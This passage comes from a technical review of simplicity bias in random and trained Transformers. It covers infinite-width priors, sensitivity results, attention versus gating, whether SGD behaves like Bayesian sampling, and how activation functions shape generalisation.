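Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, used the same limit to study running time. They say a Transformer captures a task if, after training on problems up to size $T_0$, it can handle size $T$ with only about $\log(T/T_0)$ further examples. After training, an infinitely wide network's prediction is a weighted sum of table entries between the new input and the training examples. Random sampling can estimate each entry in about $T^3$ steps. If the network captured a task, computing this sum would solve the task, so the network cannot capture any task that requires much more than $T^3$ steps. If finite networks approach the limit at the rate Davidovich and Ringel assume, the bound falls to about $T^2$.

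A Transformer of fixed size performs only about $T^2$ operations per prediction, so the result means that unlimited width does not help. In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments with finite models, Transformers captured sorting, a copying task and, on average, a string-matching task. They failed at parsing a context-free grammar, as the theory predicts, but also at finding shortest paths and minimum cuts in graphs, even with 40 layers, although the bound permits both. Davidovich and Ringel suspect that most of the prior's weight lies on much simpler functions that depend on few tokens. Their bound does not show this, and it hardly overlaps with the sensitivity results, since PARITY is highly sensitive but takes only one pass through the string to compute.

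### The effects of the components do not add up

The calculation composes the components rather than adding their effects. In the ablation by Li and colleagues, attention layers alone created no similarity between unrelated sequences, but adding them to the MLP layers raised the similarity from 0.25 to 0.46. If the effects were additive, the similarity would have stayed at 0.25.

Measuring similarity on another scale, such as a logarithmic one, would not make the effects of attention and MLP layers additive. Similarity is zero in a network without any layers, and adding attention leaves it at zero. If the effects were additive on some scale, attention would also make no difference to a network with MLP layers, but it nearly doubles the similarity there.

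The order of the components matters too. In the simplified model of Li and colleagues, averaging after a ReLU layer gave a similarity of 0.98. Averaging first leaves the similarity at zero, and the ReLU layer then raises it to only 0.32. The layer-by-layer measurements in the 12-layer model fit this explanation. In each block of GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP, so the first attention layer has no similarity to amplify. The full model and the MLP-only model differed only from the second block onwards.

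Layer normalisation interacts with the activation function in a similar way. In the table, it rescales vectors without changing the angles between them, so it causes no contraction on its own. But it makes the inputs to GELU large enough for GELU's asymmetry to matter, as described earlier.

Whether a component has an effect by itself also depends on the measure. Attention by itself brings the vectors within a sequence closer together, but not the vectors of different sequences. A list of components that raise or lower complexity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and the rest of the network.

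### Does attention raise or lower complexity?

A component can behave differently in an MLP and in a Transformer. SELU, for example, gave simple functions in MLPs but complex sequences in GPT-2. Teney and colleagues expect attention to raise complexity, by analogy with gating in MLPs, but the work on sensitivity and contraction suggests that attention lowers it.

With two tokens, attention really is a gate. If the scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output is

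$$v_2 + \sigma(s_1-s_2)\,(v_1-v_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that Teney and colleagues used for gating. With 100 tokens, the shares still depend on the input, but they must sum to one, so a typical token gets about 1%. A gate in an MLP has no such constraint. The analogy is therefore good for very short inputs and gets worse as they grow. In the GPT-2 experiment, the context grew from one token to about 100, so both cases occurred within each generated sequence.

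The weight scale matters as well. One can split the output of attention into a plain average and a remainder that depends on the scores. For long sequences of unrelated tokens, and scores with a moderate standard deviation $s$, the remainder makes up a fraction

$$1-e^{-s^2}$$

of the output's variance. At GPT-2's usual initial weights, $s$ is about 0.3, so the remainder accounts for only 9%. At $s=1$ it accounts for 63%.

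But weight scale cannot fully explain the conflict, because the random Transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues had low sensitivity even with very large weights, when each head selects one position instead of averaging. The choice of measure explains it better, since the same network can have low sensitivity and still contain high Fourier frequencies. Changing a single symbol seldom changes which position a head selects, so sensitivity is low. But when the input vectors move continuously, the output jumps whenever a head switches to another position, and jumps require high frequencies.

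The two sides also compare attention with different baselines. A Transformer without attention ignores every token except the last, so its normalised average sensitivity on $N$ symbols is at most $1/N$. Adding attention can only raise the sensitivity to the other tokens. Attention lowers sensitivity only relative to another way of combining positions, such as an LSTM or a fully connected layer.

For an untrained Transformer with standard weights and a context of more than a few tokens, I expect "averaging" to describe attention better than "gating", because the averaging part is much larger.

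### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Li and colleagues' comparison of two model families shows how much the other components matter. Both small models have 12 layers, 12 heads, a width of 768 and the same kind of random initial weights. Yet the favourite token ranked first for 2.6% to 6.75% of random inputs in the GPT-2-style model and for only 0.06% to 0.09% in the LLaMA-style one.

The LLaMA figures are close to chance. The reported p-values are consistent with 10,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the most frequently predicted token was predicted six to nine times. If 10,000 tokens were picked uniformly at random, the most common one would typically appear four or five times. Randomly drawn output vectors also differ slightly in length, and tokens with longer vectors are predicted more often, which would explain part of the remaining excess. For GPT-2, the p-values are consistent with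 2,000 sequences, so the most frequently predicted token was predicted 52 to 135 times, compared with two or three by chance.

Both models have attention, and both use rotary position embeddings, so neither can explain the gap. The standard LLaMA-2 design differs from GPT-2 in several other ways:

| | GPT-2 style | LLaMA style | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | GELU | Swish multiplied by a second, linear signal | Yes |
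| Normalisation | Subtracts the mean | Does not subtract the mean | Unlikely, since this affects only one of 768 directions |
| Output matrix | Same as the embedding matrix | Separate | No, it should work the other way |
| Vocabulary | About 50,300 tokens | 32,000 tokens | No, the difference is too small |

A shared output matrix favours the latest token. That token was random in this test, so the matrix favoured a different token each time, which should have made the token GPT-2 favoured most less dominant.

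The MLP layer is the best candidate. In LLaMA, each hidden neuron multiplies a Swish output by a linear signal with its own random weights. The linear signal is positive as often as negative, so the product averages zero even though Swish does not. If two inputs have similarity $\rho$, and $g(\rho)$ is the similarity after Swish alone, a very wide gated layer gives

$$g_{\text{gated}}(\rho) = \rho\, g(\rho).$$

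This is zero for unrelated inputs, so the layer cannot create a shared direction. Since $g(\rho)$ is at most 1, the layer also reduces any existing similarity, which agrees with the slight decrease Wang and colleagues measured in their LLaMA-style model. Attention therefore has almost no similarity to amplify.

Gating thus makes the Transformer's predictions more varied, as one might expect from the MLP experiments of Teney and colleagues, but for a different reason. In their MLPs, gating created high frequencies, while here it removes a shared direction. An MLP experiment can therefore correctly indicate whether a component will make a Transformer's predictions more or less varied without identifying the mechanism. Comparing the two models cannot prove that gating is responsible, because they differ in several components at once.

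### An ablation that could decide the matter

A better experiment would change one component at a time and use the same measure throughout. Simply deleting attention would not be a fair test, because the network would then ignore most of its input. It would be more informative to separate the two ingredients of attention, the averaging and the dependence on the input. This takes four ways of mixing $T$ positions:

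| | Weights fixed in advance | Weights depend on the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive shares that sum to one | Equal average | Standard softmax attention |
| Positive and negative weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Fixed random mixing | Rescaled scores without the softmax |

The version without the softmax is a usable network. Hron and colleagues trained image classifiers with it, and it did better than softmax attention.

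Testing each version with three MLP types (GELU, tanh and gated Swish), two context lengths (such as 16 and 256) and two layer-normalisation scales would take 48 combinations. With 500 random networks for each, the experiment needs 24,000 networks but no training. Everything else should stay the same, including the embeddings and the output matrix.

A suitable measure is the probability that replacing one random token other than the last changes the top-ranked next token. It works for all 48 combinations and does not depend on a long chain of generated tokens. Estimating it from the infinite-width table as well would test how well the calculation describes networks of ordinary size.

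If attention acts mainly as a multiplicative interaction, the networks whose weights depend on the tokens should be more sensitive than those with fixed weights. If dilution by averaging matters most, the networks with positive shares should be less sensitive than those with mixed signs, and the gap should widen with context length. If contraction matters most, that gap should be much larger with GELU than with tanh or gated Swish. If the effects are additive, the gap should be about the same for all three MLP types.

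Averaging also shrinks the output of attention relative to the residual connection, which could lower sensitivity by itself. Repeating the runs with positive shares, but with the output at position $i$ multiplied by $\sqrt{i}$, would test this. Li and colleagues used the same correction for a different purpose. Greedy decoding from the same 24,000 networks would then show whether the less sensitive ones also generate more compressible sequences.

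## Does the prior before training predict the trained model?

The prior over functions matters in practice only if it helps predict what gradient descent produces. The boldest hypothesis is that training acts roughly like drawing random networks until one fits the data. A trained network would then be a typical sample from the posterior, and the optimiser would just be a fast way to find one.

### Training as a fast random search

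Mingard, Valle Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. For a function $f$ that fits a training set $S$, they compared how often training ends at $f$ with how often random networks that fit $S$ compute $f$. Bhattamishra and colleagues summarise the result as

$$P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S),$$

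where $P_B$ is the posterior from random draws. The tests covered fully connected networks, convolutional networks (a design for images) and LSTMs, but not Transformers. Nobody can draw networks until one happens to fit thousands of examples, so the researchers estimated the right-hand side from the infinite-width limit. Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations do not directly apply to networks of ordinary size.

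Chiang and colleagues (2022) searched for weights without using gradients and reported that the networks they found generalised no worse than networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the test by guessing weights at random and found that networks trained with SGD generalised better. They attribute the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation.

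Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most 32 training examples, which is close to the limit of this method. A uniformly random function fits 32 binary labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. The prior improves these odds when the labels follow a simple rule, but each additional example or class makes guessing slower.

Pakman and colleagues also see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. If simple functions fill most of weight space and the true function is simple, solutions that generalise well will be common. They point out that the hypothesis cannot be a basic fact about a network, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the task, while simplicity bias does not.

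### What a large share of weight space guarantees

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a bound on the error of a random network that fits its training data. The simplest version of the argument takes three steps. Suppose the true function has prior probability $p$, and the $N$ training examples are independent random draws. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits all the examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. On average, the bad functions that survive therefore have a total prior probability of at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The true function always survives, so all the survivors together have at least $p$. The probability that a random network which fits the data is bad is therefore, on average, at most

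$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon N}}{p}.$$

To push this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. If the true function has a prior probability of one in a million, about 370 examples guarantee an error below 5% with 99% probability. With equal odds on all functions of seven bits, $p=2^{-128}$ and the formula asks for about 1,870 examples, although only 128 different inputs exist. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can come with a good guarantee if its prior favours the true function. Buzaglo and colleagues apply this to functions that a narrow network can compute, which get a comparatively large share of a wider network's weight space.

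The guarantee covers random draws, not gradient descent. A tiny $p$ makes the bound useless but does not prove that learning fails.

### Counting networks that guessing cannot find

In 2026, Yang and colleagues estimated how much of weight space gives each level of test accuracy, using simulation methods from molecular physics and much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein used. Pakman and colleagues reported that typical weight settings with low training error often generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one example the effect vanished once the network was wide enough. This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein.

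Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, so that weight space is a finite list. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore $2^{75{,}958}$ settings. To count how many settings have each combination of training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

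$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $g$ is the current estimate of the count and the primes mark the proposed setting. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the next visit less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative sizes. The longest run took 645 hours.

The networks classified handwritten digits or items of clothing into ten classes. The table averages test accuracy over three architectures and both datasets.

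| Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent on all examples at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

The advantage of full gradient descent over random sampling falls from 26.8 to 10.7 percentage points as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The trend has exceptions. For the deeper network on handwritten digits, the advantage grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600.

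The gap narrows in large part because both methods make fewer errors as the training set grows. Full gradient descent made 39% fewer errors than random sampling with both 30 and 300 examples, and 37% fewer with 600, so its relative advantage hardly changed. But random sampling achieved 44% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 examples and 85% with 600. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the prior accounts for much of the generalisation in these networks, but weak evidence that the optimiser stops mattering.

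### Which starting weights training forgets

Das and colleagues provide another test of the strong claim with the image classifiers described at the start, which they trained from different initial weight scales. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, all the networks fitted the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale, $\sigma_w=0.1$, to 58.6% at the largest, $\sigma_w=2.5$. The researchers call this dependence on the initial scale "initialisation memory".

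The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output using its mean and spread across the batch. If it follows every convolution, as it usually does, multiplying the initial weights by a constant leaves the predicted classes unchanged. The prior over classifiers is then practically the same at every scale, and so is the posterior. If SGD sampled from the posterior, the networks should have been about equally accurate. The 26-point difference in accuracy is therefore evidence against the strong claim for this type of training.

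A likely cause is how fast the weights change direction. In this kind of network, making the weights $c$ times larger makes their gradients $c$ times smaller, so each step turns the weights by $1/c^2$ as much. At $\sigma_w=2.5$, the weights initially turn 625 times more slowly than at $\sigma_w=0.1$.

Das and colleagues explain how training forgets with a network that has two weights and computes $abx$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $gb$ and with respect to $b$ is $ga$, where $g$ is a common factor. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $a'=a-\eta gb$ and $b'=b-\eta ga$, so

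$$a'^2-b'^2 = (a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2g^2).$$

With tiny steps, $a^2-b^2$ hardly changes during training, so the final weights still depend on the initial ones. Each step shrinks this difference by an amount that grows with the square of the learning rate. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, removes the difference much faster, at a rate proportional to the learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also remove it at this faster rate.

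The experiments on the larger networks are consistent with this. Extending SGD at a low learning rate from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the spread almost unchanged. A learning rate ten times higher, combined with strong weight decay, reduced it to 0.3 points. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images reduced it to zero and gave the highest accuracy, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the useful preference for simple functions comes from regularisation during training and not from the prior. Their results do not quite establish this, because training that removes the effect of the weights' scale could still be sampling from a posterior that never depended on the scale.

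### Sensitivity in trained Transformers

None of these comparisons used a Transformer. The evidence for Transformers is less direct, because studies compare general properties of random and trained networks rather than the probabilities of individual functions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each labelled by a coin toss. Two such strings typically differ in about 20 bits, so the labels hardly constrain how a network responds when a single bit flips. The trained network's sensitivity therefore depends mostly on the learner. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but once the networks fitted every label, it was consistently lower in the Transformers than in the LSTMs. The two architectures rank in the same order before and after training, as expected if the prior carries over. This is a much weaker result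 than $P_{\mathrm{SGD}} \approx P_B$, because the experiment did not include random networks that fit the same labels.

The researchers also trained both architectures on sparse parities, which depend on the parity of only a few bits. With four relevant bits out of 40 and 30,000 examples, Transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on new strings. When the target was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well and Transformers did not. Another test used ten random functions, each depending on five bits out of 50, with 10% of the training labels wrong. Transformers learned all ten functions perfectly. LSTMs fitted the training labels, including the wrong ones, but struggled to get above 75% accuracy on new strings.

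The sparse-parity runs with noisy labels do not fit random search either. A search that stops only when a network fits every label would reject the true function, which disagrees with the wrong labels. The Transformers nevertheless converged on the true function without fitting those labels. A softer posterior can allow for this by lowering a function's probability for each error instead of ruling the function out. According to Kövér and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) extended the generalisation bound to such posteriors.

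Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success on sparse parities. The difficulty of finding the right bits also matters. The number of computational steps that gradient methods need grows as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. Their Transformers did not generalise well on parities with five relevant bits out of 100, although these functions have lower normalised sensitivity than the four-bit parity that the models did learn.

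The evidence from real data is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that Transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs after training on two collections of sentences and film reviews. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find that Transformers were less sensitive on language tasks, and also less sensitive than MLPs and convolutional networks on image tasks. The studies may disagree because they defined a small change to a text differently. Vasudeva and colleagues also built a dataset with two equally accurate solutions and found that a one-layer attention model learned the less sensitive one. Training a network explicitly for lower sensitivity made it more robust to corrupted images.

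Vasudeva and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem about attention without the softmax, in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, as long as the weights stay close to their initial values, the neural tangent kernel describes the bias of gradient descent. This kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, computed from the gradients of the untrained network. The theorem shows that gradient descent then learns a product of $k$ input bits at least as fast as a product of $k+2$ bits. It does not compare even numbers of bits with odd numbers, and it allows ties.

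The same theorem holds for the table that describes the prior over functions. But the two tables generally differ, because the prior's table corresponds to training only the last layer. So even in this ideal case, the trained network can be predicted from the untrained one without being a sample from the posterior.

Kövér and colleagues measured full sensitivity profiles after training models on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. All the models learned MAJORITY perfectly, and their sensitivities clustered at 0 and at about half the string length, as they should. On PARITY, training produced some strings with higher sensitivity but not the correct profile. The researchers conclude that the bias towards low sensitivity persists through training.

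FIRST complicates that conclusion. The models also learned FIRST perfectly, with sensitivity 1 on the strings tested, whereas random Transformers of the same kind have sensitivity at or near 0 on the vast majority of strings. Training therefore moved these networks well outside the range of typical random ones. The prior correctly predicted that PARITY would be harder to learn than MAJORITY, but Transformers learned FIRST at this length even though it has no zero-sensitivity strings.

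### Traces of the random seed

Li and colleagues looked for traces of the particular weights a model started with. They trained a small model for one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and fed it random sequences before and after training. They took the 50 entries of the final hidden vector with the highest average values in the untrained model and checked whether these entries still rose and fell on the same inputs. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model from a different seed, but they were higher on average throughout training.

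Their identification method, SeedPrint, uses this shift to decide whether two models have a common origin. It finds the entries that are high on average in both models and computes how strongly each entry correlates between the models across thousands of random inputs. It then tests whether these correlations are higher than those between two tables of noise, and counts a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

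| Comparison of 12-layer models | p-values |
|---|---|
| Trained model and its own starting weights, four seeds | 0.0028 to about $10^{-9}$ |
| Trained model and the starting weights of another seed, four pairs | 0.096 to 0.49 |

Every result is correct, although the models in the second row were all trained on the same data in the same order. The method also identified a model after further training on computer code, which four other methods failed to do. It also matched five public models to Llama-2-7B, the model they were derived from. These last two tests compare trained models with the earlier trained models they came from, so they do not show that anything from the random initialisation remained after training.

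With thousands of inputs, even a weak correlation can produce a small p-value, so the small p-values here do not show a large effect. SeedPrint detects the trace of a particular seed, so its result does not address the prior over functions, which describes what most seeds have in common. The models in the table were LLaMA-style, which have almost no favourite token before training, so SeedPrint does not depend on the strong token preferences found in GPT-2-style models.

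### Training only the embeddings

Another way to connect random and trained networks is to keep most of the random weights. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding and output layers of two-layer Transformers and left the attention and MLP weights at their random values. The tasks were adding numbers modulo 199, looking up the value that followed a given marker, adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance.

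| Task | Random inner weights, width 1,024 | Random inner weights, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Looking up a value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

The wide random Transformers solved every task. Their embeddings for modular addition placed the numbers on circles, as those of fully trained models do. When only the output layer was trained, test accuracy on modular addition was 0.4%, so the random network also needs suitable input embeddings to solve the task.

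Random inner weights were much less useful for storing arbitrary facts. A fully trained model of width 128 memorised 80.5% of a list of random associations, while the embedding-only model memorised 4.5%. The fully trained model stored 2.88 bits per trainable weight, compared with 0.41 for the embedding-only model. Embedding-only models could produce grammatical but largely nonsensical text, and they had to be much wider to match fully trained ones.

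Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that this flexibility is general. Consider all attention-only Transformers with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, head size $d$ and input size $d_{\text{in}}$. With probability 1, a random Transformer can imitate every one of them exactly, through a suitable embedding, if it has the same number of layers and heads and a width of at least

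$$m = \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}}, \qquad H>1.$$

The width is so large because a signal can take $H^L$ routes through the network, passing through one head per layer. The embedding needs separate room for each route to reproduce both the attention pattern and the final contribution. Finding the embedding means solving equations whose coefficients are random matrices, and these equations have a solution with probability one.

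The formula gives a width of about $8\times10^{15}$ for the small GPT-2, which has 12 layers, 12 heads of size 64 and an input size of 768. Liu and colleagues also prove that any construction that copies the attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, which is about three million for this model. Their proof extends to residual connections and gated MLP layers, which require even greater widths, but not to standard layer normalisation.

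A suitable embedding may also be hard to find. On a task that requires following two links in a sequence, random attention-only networks of the required width reached 30.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised accuracy to 85.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of optimisation.

These results show that a function can be extremely rare under the prior and still be reachable from nearly every random initialisation. Almost no Transformer performs modular addition when its inner weights and embeddings are both random. But if the network is wide enough, almost every draw of the inner weights has some embedding that makes the network perform it.

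### From probability zero before training to probability zero after

Kövér and colleagues argue that their theorem about random Transformers has consequences for trained ones. If a set of functions $F$ has probability zero under the prior, then

$$P(F \mid S) \le \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} = 0,$$

provided the training data have positive probability. Exact Bayesian updating can never give such functions a positive probability. The researchers acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian, but they regard the connection as close enough for the prior to limit what trained Transformers can learn.

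For gradient descent, the argument needs a further premise. Take a single weight $w$ with a Gaussian starting value and the loss $(w-3)^2$. One step gives

$$w' - 3 = (1-2\eta)(w-3).$$

With a learning rate of 1/2, the weight reaches exactly 3 from every starting point, so an outcome with prior probability zero becomes certain. The missing premise is that no training step maps a region of weight space with positive volume to a set with zero volume. For a smooth loss, this holds if the learning rate is small compared with the inverse of the largest curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of reaching exactly 3 stays zero after any number of steps. But 100 steps shrink the distance to 3 by a factor of about five billion, so the zero probability makes no practical difference.

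The premise therefore guarantees only that a probability of exactly zero stays zero. Training can raise a probability of one in a trillion to near certainty, even with small steps.

In the theorem, the event with probability zero is that one set of weights computes FIRST with a fixed margin on strings of every length. On strings of a single length, if some weights give every correct answer with a positive margin, slightly different weights usually do so too, and the function has positive probability. Transformers that learn FIRST on 100-bit strings therefore do not contradict the theorem, and even an exact Bayesian learner could do the same. If the premise holds, the theorem's prediction for gradient descent is that a trained Transformer almost surely fails on long enough strings.

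In practice, layer normalisation includes a small positive constant. For networks with this constant, this prediction does not depend on probabilities, because the limit that Kövér and colleagues proved for them applies to every weight setting in a bounded range, whether trained or random.

### Architecture as a common cause

Teney and colleagues propose that the architecture causes the complexity of both the random network and the trained one, rather than the first causing the second. It does so by shaping the whole of weight space, including the regions that training passes through. They support this with training runs that started from a complex solution instead of ordinary random weights. If such a run produces a simple function, the simplicity cannot have come from the starting point.

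Such runs can rule out the starting function as the cause, but they do not show that the architecture is responsible, because the optimiser may also introduce a bias. In experiments by Das and colleagues, changing only the optimiser greatly changed how well the same architecture generalised from large initial weights.

A cleaner test would vary only the prior and keep the architecture and optimiser fixed. Tanh networks are suitable for this, but batch-normalised networks are not, because changing their weight scale barely changes their prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that large initial weights weaken the simplicity bias of random tanh networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that large initial weights also harm generalisation after training. This is evidence against the view that only the architecture matters, but it does not prove that the prior is responsible, because weight scale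 also affects training speed.

Li and colleagues changed the Transformer architecture in a way that affected the model both before and after training. Trained language models often give the first token of a sequence a large share of attention, whichever token it is, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token already stands out in an untrained model because, as described earlier, the output of attention shrinks at later positions. To cancel this difference, Li and colleagues multiplied the output at position $i$ by $\sqrt{i/T}$, where $T$ is the maximum sequence length. After 200,000 training steps, almost no heads had an attention sink, and the model predicted text about as well as the standard one.

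They interpret this as evidence that the initial difference causes the later sink. But the multiplication stayed in place throughout training, so it changed the architecture as well as the starting point. Applying it at the first step and then gradually removing it would show whether the sink comes from the initial difference or the changed architecture.

If the common-cause account is mostly right, random networks should predict differences between architectures better than differences between initialisations of one architecture. I expect this to hold for most language models, because people usually train them with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which Das and colleagues found largely erased the effect of the initial scale. But they tested only image classifiers, and they name language-model training as one of the most pressing cases to study next.

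## Does a bias towards simple functions suit the task?

Even if the prior carries over into the trained model, it helps only if the functions it favours suit the task. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are mostly simple, so a single learner with a simplicity bias can work on nearly all tasks. Teney and colleagues agree that this bias often matches real data, but argue that the best level of complexity depends on the task and that some tasks call for a bias towards more complex functions.

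### The case for one general learner

Under the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right on average across all possible ways of assigning binary labels to inputs. This average gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are noise without any pattern to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that does well on the labellings that have a pattern.

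Goldblum and colleagues use trained classifiers to show that real labels are different. If a classifier $p$ gives the correct label $y_i$ of input $x_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, a code based on the classifier can store that label in $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. Apart from small extra terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of all $n$ labels, given the inputs, is therefore at most

$$K(Y \mid X) \le -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) + K(p),$$

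where $K(p)$ is the length of the classifier's shortest description. Suppose there are a million binary labels, the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, and its description takes 300,000 bits. The labels then take about 452,000 bits instead of a million. Random labels almost never compress like this. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two image collections and of most of the tables they tried.

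They also tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data suits another. They turned tables, such as records of airline delays, into images in which each pixel held the value of one column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Convolutional networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but such patterns have no meaning in these images. The network still generalised well, and a bound on its error, based on its compressed size after training, nearly matched the actual error.

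They recommend a flexible learner with a soft preference for simple solutions. As an example, they combined GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with ViT, a Transformer for images. GoogLeNet does better on small datasets and ViT on large ones. A penalty on ViT's share of the combined output gave good results on both, because the combination then used ViT only where the data justified it. The need for the penalty suggests that the Transformer's own bias towards simplicity was too weak for the small datasets.

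These results show that one kind of bias is useful across very different data, but a network can do much better than chance and still be far from the best possible performance. The results also come from trained networks, so they do not isolate the contribution of the prior. Goldblum and colleagues note that a Transformer does a limited amount of computation per input, so there are many short programs that would generalise well but that it cannot run.

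### Modular arithmetic and coloured digits

Teney and colleagues state their claim formally. Let $C(F)$ be the complexity of the target function, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the preferred complexities of two architectures. Then

$$|C(F)-g(c_1)| < |C(F)-g(c_2)| \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the first architecture generalises better.}$$

The function $g$ converts the complexity of a random network into that of a trained one. The theory specifies only that $g$ is monotonic, so it predicts the direction in which the best architecture shifts as tasks get harder, but not which architecture is best for a given task.

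Neural Redshift tests this with modular arithmetic. The input is a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label is 1 if their sum modulo $M$ is at most $M/2$. As the sum increases, the label changes twice in every $M$ steps, so a smaller $M$ means a higher frequency. Teney and colleagues trained four-layer MLPs on this task with $M=10$, $7$ and $4$. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three values but generalised only for $M=10$.

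For other activation functions, the researchers adjusted the bias with a constant $\alpha$, called the prefactor, so that each layer computes $\phi(\alpha(Wx+b))$. With a suitable prefactor, some of these networks learned all three versions. For the Gaussian activation, the best prefactor increased as $M$ got smaller, as the theory predicts.

They used a prefactor instead of larger initial weights to avoid side effects on the optimisation, but the prefactor also affects the optimisation. They trained with Adam, whose step size hardly depends on the overall size of the gradients. A layer with prefactor $\alpha$ therefore behaves like an ordinary layer whose weights start $\alpha$ times larger and also move $\alpha$ times as far at each step. Some of the benefit on the harder versions may come from this higher learning rate rather than from the prior.

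The three versions also have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their programs differ in only one number. The failure of ReLU networks is therefore consistent with the claim that real data have short descriptions. But it contradicts another assumption in the argument for a general learner, that a network's simplicity bias favours whatever has a short description.

In the coloured-digit task, Teney and colleagues added a column of grey pixels (the "colour") to images of handwritten digits. The network had to output the digit's value, scaled between 0 and 1. In training, the brightness of the column also indicated this value, except in 3% of the images, where it was random. To see which feature the network used, the researchers tested it on one set of images where only the digit was informative and another where only the colour was.

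Networks with small prefactors, whose random versions had low LZ complexity, relied on the colour. Performance on the digit peaked at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones. It fell fastest for sine, whose complexity also rose fastest. The researchers define the score as one minus the mean absolute error and treat 0.5 as chance. But a network that always answers 0.5 would score about 0.72, so moderately high scores mean little.

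The experiment shows that a simplicity bias can lead a network to use the wrong feature, a failure called shortcut learning. However, colour is the wrong feature only because the researchers intended the network to read the digit. The training data alone gives little reason to ignore a simple feature that is nearly always right.

Matching the level of complexity was not enough for good generalisation. In the modular task, some activation functions failed at every prefactor. A complexity score leaves out much of a function's shape, which also has to fit the task.

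A network with a low-complexity prior can still learn a complex function. In the photograph test described earlier, Teney and colleagues also shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This returned ReLU networks to low complexity, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had gained in training. Gradient descent had therefore found the precise combinations of weights that ReLU networks need to represent complex functions.

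### Learning the activation function from data

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* searches for better activation functions by representing each one as a spline made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the spline fixed, and an outer loop then changes the spline to reduce the error on held-out data. Every round starts with new random weights and a new division of the data, so that the spline does not suit only one network.

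For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. Splines that started as ReLU turned into something close to GELU, while those that started at zero became wavelets (short bursts of oscillation) and worked about as well. So a standard activation function may not be the only good one, even where it is nearly optimal.

When the same networks had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, ReLU networks became less accurate, and learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy. The more accurate networks also had more complex functions, meaning that their output rose and fell more along straight lines between training examples. The pictures and classes were the same as before, so changing only the form of the output can change which bias is best.

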